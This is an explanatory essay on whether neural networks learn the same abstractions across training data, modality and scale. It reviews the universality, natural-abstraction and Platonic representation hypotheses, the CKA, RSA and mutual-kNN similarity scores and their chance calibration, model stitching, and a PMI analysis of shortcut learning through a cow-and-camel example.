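# How learned abstractions depend on training data, modality and model strength

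## What it means for an abstraction to be universal

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An input such as a photograph passes through successive layers of simple units, called neurons, and the strengths of the connections between them (the weights) determine the output. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network gets most of the examples right. Nobody tells the network which properties of a photograph matter, yet researchers who compare separately trained networks often find similar structures in them. Some conclude that capable networks converge on a single set of abstractions, roughly what people would call concepts. The claim that different networks learn the same abstractions is called universality.

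The strength of a universality claim depends on how different the networks are. If two copies of one program agree after training on the same photographs, that is a modest finding about that program and those photographs. It would be much more surprising if a network trained only on text agreed with one trained only on pictures.

### A classifier for cows and camels

Suppose an engineer wants to train a network to tell cows from camels, and collects equal numbers of photographs of each. People mostly photograph cows on farms and camels in deserts, so 95 per cent of her cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of her camels stand on sand. In the remaining photographs, the backgrounds are swapped. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which different examples appear in the training data. In hers, a cow on sand has a probability of 2.5 per cent.

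When the network processes a photograph, each neuron in a layer takes on a value, called its activation. The list of these values is the network's *representation* of the photograph. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in that space. For example, the more green a picture contains, the further its representation might lie in one direction. The engineer's classifier may well have features for green, grass texture, horns and humps.

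An *abstraction* is a feature or summary that keeps what matters for many predictions and discards the rest. "Cow" is a good abstraction because someone who knows that an animal is a cow can predict what it eats, what noise it makes and how it will look from behind, without knowing where each hair lies. "Grass" is a good abstraction too, but it becomes a *shortcut* when a network uses it to identify cows. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. A network that relied only on the ground would label 95 per cent of the engineer's photographs correctly, but it would label every cow on a beach a camel.

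A *modality* is the kind of data a model learns from, such as text, images, audio or video. A network trained on farming manuals could learn a lot about cows without processing any pictures of them. A *stronger* model is a more capable one, usually because it has more parameters (another word for weights) or was trained with more data or computing power.

In the engineer's photographs, a grass feature and a cow feature are active on nearly the same pictures, so a network that has learned grass will look much like one that has learned cow when the two are compared on those photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, raise this concern about earlier reports of matching neurons. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Showing that two networks share an abstraction requires inputs on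 which the candidate features would respond differently, and the training data may contain few of those.

### Three hypotheses

Olah and colleagues, a team at OpenAI who studied vision networks neuron by neuron, stated the universality hypothesis as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They had some evidence that features recur across architectures (the layout of a network's layers and connections), having found curve detectors, and detectors for places where fine texture meets smooth texture, in four differently built vision networks. They had less evidence that features recur across training data, though a couple of such simple features also appeared in models trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet, both large collections of photographs. They made no claim about scale. They called their evidence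 anecdotal and left open whether most features recur as these simple ones do. They presented their claims as deliberate speculation, modeled on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

That caution seems right, and the texture-boundary detector shows why. Olah and colleagues think it helps to find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. Blurred backgrounds are common in photographs of every sort, so switching from one collection of photographs to another changes the data, but perhaps not in a way that matters for this feature.

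The natural abstraction hypothesis starts from physics rather than networks. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) asks what information about a system is still relevant far away from it. In a box of perfectly elastic bouncing balls, chaos soon wipes out any usable information about where each ball is. What remains is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which are the variables of the ideal gas law. Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three parts: that most physical systems have such low-dimensional summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same ones. The claim about architecture is much broader than that of Olah and colleagues, since it covers brains as well as networks. The abstractions are supposed to come from the environment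 itself, and a dataset is only one source of information about it. Wentworth makes no claim about scale and describes the hypothesis as an empirical one that nobody yet had the tools to test.

Some readers doubted this claim in the discussion under Wentworth's post. One commenter points out that people have nearly identical brains but still categorize things differently across cultures and academic fields. Another describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by tracking a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. These navigators have extreme difficulty with bird's-eye charts, and Western anthropologists had comparable difficulty with the imaginary island. In this example, the brain architecture and the ocean are the same for both groups, but their concepts differ along with their tools and task.

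*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim about networks, that those trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This model is the joint probability distribution of the events in the world that produce the data. The name comes from Plato's cave: pictures and sentences are shadows of one world, and models recover the world from the shadows. On this view, larger models and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence, and architecture matters little. The evidence includes a comparison in which better language models agreed more with vision models. How much of such agreement is real remains disputed. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), later work at that Swiss university found that models agree on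 which items are close neighbours but not on the overall layout.

These three theses are about different things. Olah and colleagues are concerned with individual features and the connections between them, Wentworth with concepts, and Huh and colleagues with the whole pattern of distances among a network's representations. Two networks could place the same photographs near one another, as the Platonic hypothesis requires, while one groups them by animal and the other by the ground the animal stands on. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems optimised to do well at many tasks, and grant that for a special purpose "there may be shortcuts". This limit matters for the engineer because a classifier with two labels is highly specialised.

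### Four changes an abstraction might survive

An abstraction is universal if it stays the same when something else changes, so it helps to specify what changes. The set of abstractions a network learns, *A*(*D*, *M*, *s*), depends on its training distribution *D*, its architecture and size *M*, and its random seed *s*, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. An abstraction may persist when one of these changes but not when another does.

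If *A*(*D*, *M*, *s*) and *A*(*D*, *M*, *s*′), which differ only in the seed, agree, then the abstraction is not an accident of one training run. But it could still be a shortcut, because we should expect a good shortcut to appear across seeds too. The engineer could train her classifier ten times and get ten grass detectors, since grass predicts the label equally well in every run.

New training data can expose the shortcut if they differ from the old data in the right respect. A second collection of farm and desert photographs would have the same flaw as the first. But if cows appear equally often on grass, sand, snow and tarmac, a network trained on the photographs gains nothing from using the ground to identify them. "Trained on different data" can describe either case, so reports of agreement across datasets mean little without knowing what the datasets had in common.

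A change of modality is a more drastic change of data, because even the form of the input differs. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) ranks the evidence by how the models' training differs. If stronger models agree after training on the same data, they may just be better at picking up its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is more compelling, and agreement between vision and language models is more compelling still. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the cross-modal test cannot replace the others. People who write about cows also write about pastures, so a text model can inherit the same association that misleads the image classifier. The choice of test inputs also matters. In the same article, Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objects that the captioned Wikipedia pictures used by Huh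 and colleagues contained very similar information in picture and text by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words.

The last factor is model strength. A stronger model trained on the engineer's photographs might represent the animal's shape in addition to the grass, or it might pick up subtler regularities of the collection that the weaker model missed. The definition of strength doesn't determine which will happen. Stronger models have also usually had more data, and often different data, so comparing a weak model with a strong one tends to change *D* and *M* together. If the two models learn the same abstraction, it has persisted through both changes at once, but if they learn different ones, we can't tell from the comparison which change was responsible.

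### Strong and conditional universality

Strong universality is the claim that networks learn the same abstractions whatever their training data. Conditional universality limits this claim to networks with similar training data.

Taken literally, the strong form is trivially false, because a camel feature is useless to a network whose data contain no camels. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one defender of natural abstractions grants that a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island would probably never form the abstraction "snow". The defender makes a narrower claim, that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set, so two minds that both have a notion of snow cannot have notions that are arbitrarily close and yet different. On this view, data determine which abstractions a mind picks up, but not what those abstractions are.

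The strong form is therefore more charitably read as covering only things that both datasets contain. Read this way, it is a substantive claim that still differs from the conditional form. Suppose 95 per cent of the cows in one dataset are on grass, compared with 50 per cent in another. Both datasets contain cows, camels, grass and sand, and only the frequencies differ. The strong form implies that networks trained on the two datasets should learn the same abstraction of a cow, while the conditional form allows the network trained on the first to learn something more like cow-on-grass.

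*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the conditional form by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs came to look alike because water imposes the same demands on any fast swimmer. But the shared shape also depends on a backbone, and squid, which have none, look quite different. Abstractions might likewise converge under similar data and pressures but still depend on architecture, sensors and training. The post's main example is work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers, where agreement with people on ordinary photographs hid a difference that depended on the network's design. An ordinary classifier labels an apple correctly, but when someone adds barely visible noise, it labels the apple a toaster with high confidence. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions came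 much closer to human judgement. The changes needed to fool them were ones people could recognise, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur.

One reply to the post argues that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that these are close to universal. If learners must share more than these pressures to converge, the reply argues, the hypothesis loses the strength that made it interesting. The main question seems to be whether these pressures are enough. The pressure to save time and memory does not obviously favour learning the cow over the grass, since grass may well take less computation to detect and predicts nearly as well on the engineer's data.

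Formal results so far are conditional. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's internal variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's, so that translation between the two is possible. It assumes that both agents have already converged on the same predictive distribution over what they observe. Two classifiers that disagree about how likely an animal on sand is to be a camel do not meet that assumption. Huh and colleagues likewise concede that models with access to fundamentally different information cannot reach the same representation. James Betker of OpenAI, quoted on Willison's weblog (2024), reported informally that models trained long enough on one dataset all converge to the same point, which the dataset alone determines. He was describing models' behavior rather than their representations, but if he is right, models trained on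 different data should be expected to converge to a different point.

Conditional universality is easier to defend, but it becomes untestable if "similar data" just means "data that lead to the same abstractions". It needs an independent account of which differences between training distributions matter and how large they must be.

Much safety research depends on how universal abstractions are. Olah and colleagues suggest that if the strong form held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it on each new model; if universality were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Wentworth is interested in human values, which concern trees, cars and other people, not atoms. Pointing an AI system at such things requires locating the corresponding concepts inside it, and *Why Care About Natural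 Latents?* warns that a network can closely match people in the text or images it produces while its internals are wildly different from theirs. If universality is conditional, reusing a catalogue of features and locating human concepts both remain partly possible, but each reuse requires checking that the new model's training data resemble the old model's in the relevant respects. An auditor who looks for one model's known shortcuts in a stronger model needs to make the same check.

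## Measuring whether two models represent things alike

Most similarity scores compare relations among inputs, because researchers cannot compare two networks neuron by neuron. A layer may have 768 neurons in one network and 4,096 in the other, and even when the numbers match, the twelfth neuron of one has no special connection to the twelfth neuron of the other. A researcher instead runs the same *n* inputs through both networks and checks whether inputs that lie close together in the first network's representation also lie close together in the second's. If one network takes pictures and the other takes text, each input is a picture paired with its caption.

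The first network's representations form a table *X*, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and the second network's form a table *Y*. Each row stands for the same input in both tables, but the columns need not correspond.

### Three similarity scores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each column's average, which centres the cloud of points on zero. The linear version is then

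CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. For each network, write down the inner product of every pair of inputs, which is large when their representations point the same way from the centre. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting *n* × *n* tables. It lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the tables are proportional.

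Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change its CKA score, so the score does not depend on which neuron carries which feature. It also depends very little on directions in which the representation varies little. Suppose one network encodes both grass and cows, with cows having a tenth of the spread of grass, while another encodes only grass. If each animal appears equally often on each background in the test photographs, their CKA works out to 1/√(1 + 0.1⁴), or about 0.99995, even though the second network does not encode cows.

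Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It takes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network (for example, one minus the correlation of their two rows) and asks whether both networks put the pairs in the same order:

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = corr(rank *D*(*X*), rank *D*(*Y*)),

where *D*(*X*) lists all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances in the first network. RSA ignores the sizes of the distances and keeps only their order. It also gives every pair the same weight, so close pairs hardly count. Among 1,024 inputs there are 523,776 pairs, and in fewer than 2 per cent of them is one input among the ten nearest neighbours of the other.

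Mutual kNN looks only at those close pairs. For each input *i*, it takes the *k* nearest neighbours in each network, *N*(*i*; *X*) and *N*(*i*; *Y*), and averages the share they have in common:

mutual kNN(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*(*i*; *X*) ∩ *N*(*i*; *Y*)| / *k*.

If *k* = 2 and the nearest neighbours of photograph 1 are photographs 2 and 3 in one network and photographs 3 and 4 in the other, the two lists share photograph 3, so photograph 1 scores 1/2. The mutual kNN score is the average of these scores over all the photographs. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, their order within the list, or anything outside the list.

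Whether 1/2 is a high score depends on the number of photographs. With four, it is the lowest possible score, because any two pairs drawn from photographs 2, 3 and 4 share at least one photograph. With 1,024, two networks with nothing in common would average about 0.002.

Some scores are also stricter than others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that two networks that agree on all distances must agree on every neighbour list, but the reverse does not hold. For example, stretching large distances more than small ones, while keeping their order, leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can lower CKA. So the same pair of networks can have a high mutual kNN and a low CKA without contradiction.

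### How unrelated representations get high scores

The Platonic hypothesis rests on a trend for better models to have more similar representations. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways such a trend can appear even when the models share nothing. Larger models usually have wider layers, with more neurons in each, and more layers overall, and both can raise the similarity score.

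The effect of width comes from sampling error. Suppose *X* and *Y* each have *d* columns, filled with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (researchers call such representations white Gaussian). The true covariance between any neuron in *X* and any neuron in *Y* is zero, but in a sample of *n* inputs it comes out slightly positive or negative, with an average square of 1/(*n* − 1). CKA squares these errors before adding them, so they cannot cancel, and the *d*² of them sum to about *d*²/(*n* − 1). In the denominator, the true variances and the sampling error together come to about *d*(*n* + *d*)/(*n* − 1). Dividing one by the other gives

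CKA ≈ *d*/(*n* + *d*).

For *n* = 1,024, two sets of pure noise get a CKA score of 768/1,792, or about 0.43, at a width of 768, and 4,096/5,120, or 0.80, at a width of 4,096. A researcher who saw CKA rise from 0.43 to 0.80 as models grew might therefore wrongly conclude that the models were converging.

Variation in real representations usually concentrates in some directions, which makes the chance score lower than it would be for white representations. Shi and colleagues show that the average score over random pairings of the inputs is exactly the geometric mean of the two representations' effective dimensions, divided by *n* − 1. (The effective dimension counts directions of variation, giving less weight to weak ones.) A layer with 4,096 neurons that mostly vary together can therefore have a low chance score. But when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within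 the DINOv2 and AugReg families, always on the same 1,024 images, the score that chance pairings could reach rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

Gröger and colleagues prove that even when two representations share a fixed part of their variation, their measured CKA climbs towards 1 as width grows at a fixed sample size, whatever the true value.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random tables are a good guide to trained networks, because trained networks are highly structured. They propose that extra width lets a network place the directions of different features closer to right angles, which reduces interference between features and makes representations really more alike. In the 30 models they examined, the directions of learned features were closer to right angles in wider models, but the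 raw representations were not. Their explanation may account for some of the similarity above chance. The chance level itself remains, because Shi and colleagues' formula for it holds for any centred representations, however structured.

The other two scores, mutual kNN and RSA, do better. If two networks' neighbour lists are unrelated, each of the *k* neighbours in one list has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of appearing in the other, where *n* is the size of the gallery, the set of examples searched for neighbours. This probability is the chance level of mutual kNN, and for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 it is about 0.01, whatever the width. Each mutual kNN score therefore depends on the gallery size, which matters when researchers compare models of text and images on larger collections. RSA is a correlation, and Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level also stays near zero.

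Depth raises similarity scores because nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers often compare all of them and report the best score. Two networks with ten layers each have 100 pairs of layers to compare. If every pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing some threshold by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still have more pairs that could score highly by chance. In a simulation with purely random layers, Gröger and colleagues found higher best scores for networks of 128 layers than for networks of two. Width compounds this effect by raising the score of each pair.

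### Calibration by shuffling

The remedy of Gröger and colleagues is to measure the chance level directly, by destroying the correspondence between the two networks' inputs and computing the score again. It works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score on the true pairing. If the reported number is the best over all pairs of layers, compute every pair and take the best.
2. Shuffle the rows of *Y*, so that each picture now goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole of step 1. Every layer gets the same shuffle. Do this *K* times, with *K* between 200 and 500.
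3. Sort the true score together with the *K* shuffled ones and read off a threshold *τ* near the top. For a 5 per cent significance level and *K* = 200, it is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
4. Rescale the true score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), and set it to zero if the result is negative.

For example, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.15/0.55, or 0.27, with a threshold of 0.45, and zero with a threshold of 0.65. Perfect agreement still scores 1. The search over layers has to be repeated for each shuffle, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the best score, the scores of random networks still rose with depth.

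The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the test set contains ten frames from each of a hundred videos, a free shuffle separates frames from the same video, so the researcher has to shuffle in a way that keeps them together.

Calibration has a more serious limitation for the question of universality. Shuffling breaks every connection between the two representations, including accidental ones that come from the choice of test inputs, so calibration removes agreement due to chance but keeps agreement due to correlated features. For example, two networks for the cow and camel photographs might have one neuron each. The first outputs +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the second outputs +1 for cows and −1 for camels. They agree on 95 per cent of the photographs, so their correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With one neuron each, CKA is the square of the correlation, 0.81. Shuffled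 pairings of 1,024 photographs would have an average CKA of about 0.001, so the calibrated score is still about 0.81. If each animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the same networks would score about zero.

### What calibration did to the convergence trends

Gröger and colleagues at EPFL repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They paired language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models from five (ImageNet-21K classifiers, MAE, DINOv2, CLIP and fine-tuned CLIP), making 204 pairs. For each pair they recorded the highest similarity score across all layers. They then correlated the scores, both before and after calibration, with the language models' capability.

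| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA leaves out each input's inner product with itself, the main source of the inflation. Procrustes rotates one representation onto the other and measures how well they fit. Its figures come from a smaller set of 12 language models and four vision models. The scores that depend on the whole layout lost much or all of their trend, while neighbourhood agreement kept nearly all of it. The same happened with video. On 1,024 clips, CKA between video and language models showed no trend after calibration, while mutual kNN rose with the language models' capability once the video models were large enough.

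Calibration mostly removed the growth of global similarity with capability, although a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, if weaker than 0.86. The global similarity itself remained, since all 204 pairs scored above chance at the 5 per cent level on both kinds of measure. The result is also less damaging to the Platonic hypothesis than it may seem. Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues had reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA and had based their case on neighbour overlap.

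Gröger and colleagues also asked whether networks agree on how close neighbouring inputs are. They used a version of CKA in which similarity fades with distance, at a rate the researcher sets. When it faded so fast that only the closest inputs counted, raw scores were close to 1, but after calibration most pairs of networks scored no better than chance. They infer that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but disagree on local distances. That inference may be too strong, because when similarity fades that fast, each input resembles little besides itself in any network, and the test may have almost nothing left to compare.

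The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about things defined by their relation to other things. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and follows from it, because networks that share a whole layout also share its neighbourhoods.

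Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may itself have removed the global trend. When each shuffle repeats the search over layers, the best shuffled score, on which the threshold is based, tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, where chance scores are largest. The best true score may come from quite different layers. If the threshold grows faster than the true score as models get larger, calibration turns a rising trend into a falling one. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. The correlation barely changed in Pythia (0.93 to 0.89), where the raw score grew faster than the threshold.

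When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the CKA trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". That seems right, though some of their evidence is weak. Their LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons have only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to reach significance. They had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the best would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but doing so reversed the trend. The two papers also report different results for unbiased CKA. Calibration eliminated its trend in one paper and changed it by at most 0.06 in the other. One possible reason is that Gröger and colleagues pooled all the language models, whereas Shi and colleagues measured the trend within each family.

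The local result is also open to some doubt because it can depend on how the activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before scaling each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the mutual kNN trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend went from 0.70 to −1.00. A trend in either score is weak evidence about the models if a routine preprocessing choice can reverse it.

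Gröger and colleagues suggest that two models' neighbourhoods may agree while their layouts differ because different training objectives stretch distances differently but keep the neighbours in order. Shi and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on 136 pairs of vision and language models, looking for a single curve that would convert one network's distances into the other's. In the typical pair, allowing any rising curve instead of a straight line explained at most about a tenth of a per cent more of the discrepancy, so the networks differ by more than a rescaling of distances.

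Bangachev and colleagues give a more detailed account, in which an input has a small set of attributes, such as "cow" and "outdoors", and a network represents it as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every network, but the weights and directions depend on the network and its training. Two inputs that share many attributes are therefore close together in any good enough network, while the distances between other inputs vary with the weights. This explains the pattern, but it assumes that all networks pick out the same attributes, which a universality claim has to establish.

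### Joining one network to another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers of network *A*, the sender, and the late layers of network *B*, the receiver, and inserts a small trainable map *s* between them. The combined network computes *B*_late(*s*(*A*_early(input))). Training adjusts only *s*. If the combined network is at least as accurate as *B* on its own, researchers call *A* and *B* compatible at that layer. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and many later researchers took compatibility as a sign that the two networks capture similar information.

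The map is meant to be too simple to do any substantial computation itself. But in small image classifiers, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (*Model Stitching*, 2023) could feed a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the map produced a different representation from the one the receiver normally gets, but one that still led to the right answers.

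Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks they knew relied on different features. They started with images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour gave the answer. To control which one a network used, they trained one network on digits with random background colours and another on colours with random digits. The colour network was compatible with the digit network at all five layers they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

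Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched a network trained on plain coloured squares to one trained on grey digits, using only coloured squares to train and test the map between them. The digit network was 99 per cent accurate on its own digits. The stitched network classified the squares with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer, although the input contained no shape.

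They then replaced the sender with artificial clusters, made by drawing ten random vectors, one per class, and scattering noise around each. They fed these clusters into the digit network as if they were representations, and found them fully compatible as well. The same method worked on a classifier trained on ImageNet, where clustered noise reached 100 per cent accuracy in the later layers, compared with the classifier's own 76 per cent on photographs. They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet into one that recognised birds by their song. When stitched just before the final layer, the combined network sorted ten classes of photographs with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with the receiver's 78 per cent on birdsong.

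Smith and colleagues think that clustering explains these results. If the sender puts each class in its own clump, a simple map can send each clump to a place that the receiver already assigns to some class. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely so that the clumps overlapped. It made no difference what the clumps were based on. The noise and birdsong experiments depart from normal practice because they train the map on a task that the receiver never learned. But the first experiment with coloured digits follows the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that stitching can fail to distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature.

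A failure to stitch is also hard to interpret. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with misleading textures, which forced it to use shape, did not stitch into an ordinary ImageNet classifier; the best combination reached 49 per cent. Stitching in the reverse direction worked. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape network's weaker performance, and note that training the stitch may also miss a map that exists.

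Part of the problem is that the map is trained only to produce correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that such maps can feed the receiver activations far outside its normal range, and recommends fitting the map to the receiver's own activations on the same inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem to differences in which inputs each network treats as equivalent. A network that classifies colours represents a red 3 and a red 8 in much the same way, while one that classifies digits does not. Ordinary stitching can miss this difference because it checks only whether the output is right. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical bound on a stitched network's error in terms of a measure related to CKA, which implies that similar representations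 should stitch well but not that representations which stitch well are similar.

Smith and colleagues suggest testing similarity measures on artificial shortcut problems, such as the coloured digits, where researchers control which feature each network can learn. If a measure scores a network that learned colour as similar to one that learned digits, we have little reason to trust it on networks whose features are unknown.

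## How training data selects abstractions, and what that does to universality

Huh and colleagues give the most explicit explanation of why two networks should agree, which a similarity score can show but not explain. They derive the representation that one common kind of network approaches as its data grow without limit. Their derivation gives a reason to expect agreement between networks that learn from the same data, and it lets us calculate how two networks will differ when their data differ.

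### The endpoint of contrastive learning

A contrastive learner trains on pairs of observations. Those in a positive pair occurred close together, for example within a few moments, while those in a negative pair were sampled independently. The network assigns each observation a vector, and training adjusts the vectors until the inner product of a pair's vectors predicts the log odds that the pair is positive.

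Those odds depend on how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

It is positive if *a* and *b* tend to occur together, zero if they are independent and negative if they tend to occur apart. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, the best possible vectors satisfy

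⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*,

where *c* is the same for every pair. The full table of inner products, called a kernel, determines all the distances and angles among the representations.

Huh and colleagues extend the result to other modalities by imagining a world made of discrete events. A camera turns each event into a picture and a writer turns it into a sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do sentences. The PMI values are equal, so a vision network and a language network approach the same kernel. In a small test, the arrangement of colours they computed from co-occurrence in photographs roughly matched the arrangement in language models, and both resembled human perception. The one-to-one assumption fails for information that only one modality carries.

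The derivation changes the modality but keeps the probabilities of the events fixed. *Reality and Practice* points out that it ends in a co-occurrence statistic of the distribution that generates the data, and argues that the mathematics does not require the Platonic reality. It prefers a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the shared geometry is a snapshot of changing human practices. Whether or not one accepts that reading, *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur together in the data, which matches how often they do so in the world only if the data sample the world evenly.

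Huh and colleagues offer the PMI kernel as only one candidate for the shared representation, and Bangachev and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge to. Strictly speaking, any conclusion from the formula therefore applies only to contrastive learners of this kind.

### Two perfect learners with different geometries

In a slightly milder version of the engineer's photographs, 90 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 90 per cent of the camels stand on sand. In a second collection, each animal appears equally often on grass and sand. Both collections have equal numbers of cows and camels, and equal numbers of photographs on grass and sand, so each pairing of animal and ground would have a probability of 0.25 if the two were independent.

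| Pair | Skewed photographs | PMI | Balanced photographs | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Camel, sand | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cow, sand | 0.05 | −1.61 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Camel, grass | 0.05 | −1.61 | 0.25 | 0 |

For example, PMI(cow, grass) in the skewed photographs is ln(0.45/0.25) = ln 1.8 = 0.59.

Now compare the step from camel to cow with the step from sand to grass. The constant *c* cancels in their inner product:

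(*f*(cow) − *f*(camel)) · (*f*(grass) − *f*(sand)) = 0.59 + 0.59 + 1.61 + 1.61 ≈ 4.39

for the skewed photographs, and zero for the balanced ones. In the balanced network the two steps are at right angles, so changing the animal does not move the representation towards either ground. In the skewed network they point partly the same way. The simplest solution there puts everything on one line, with cow and grass both at 1.05 and camel and sand both at −1.05, and so gives cow and grass the same representation.

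Both learners have unlimited data and the best possible vectors for their objective, and their data contain the same animals and grounds. They still learn different geometries because the photographers stood in different places.

The network with skewed data may still have a concept of a cow. In the discussion under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter objects that clusters depend on the choice of coordinates, since colours that are close together in one standard colour system may be scattered in another. A second commenter replies by drawing dots from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions and warping the picture smoothly and reversibly. The visible clusters disappear, but the shortest description of the dots still involves two components. A cow feature could likewise survive a change of angles. It does not survive in the one-line solution, where cow and grass coincide,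 but a network with more dimensions could satisfy the same equation while keeping them apart. The PMI argument establishes that geometry depends on the data, but does not settle whether the set of concepts does too.

### Why more data does not help

Perhaps the two networks would agree if they had more data. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* makes a Bayesian argument for agreement of this sort. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible setting of a network's parameters. Each new example multiplies that probability by the likelihood of the example under the setting. After *n* examples from a distribution *P*, the odds of setting *θ*₁ over setting *θ*₂ have typically changed by a factor of about

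exp(*n* [KL(*P* ‖ *θ*₂) − KL(*P* ‖ *θ*₁)]),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly a setting approximates *P*. The factor grows exponentially with *n*, so nearly all the probability ends up on the settings that approximate *P* best. This is called posterior concentration. If the networks are flexible enough, the paper argues, those settings compute the same function and have aligned representations.

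The argument concerns a single *P*. Suppose a learner is choosing between a skewed description of the photographs, "90 per cent of cows are on grass", and a balanced one, "half of them are", with the corresponding figures for camels. On skewed photographs, the divergence of the balanced description is 0.37 per photograph, so after 100 photographs the odds in favour of the skewed description typically grow by a factor of about 10¹⁶. If a second learner starts with the same beliefs but sees 100 balanced photographs, the odds in favour of the balanced description typically grow by a factor of about 10²². More photographs of the same kinds would make both learners more certain and increase their disagreement.

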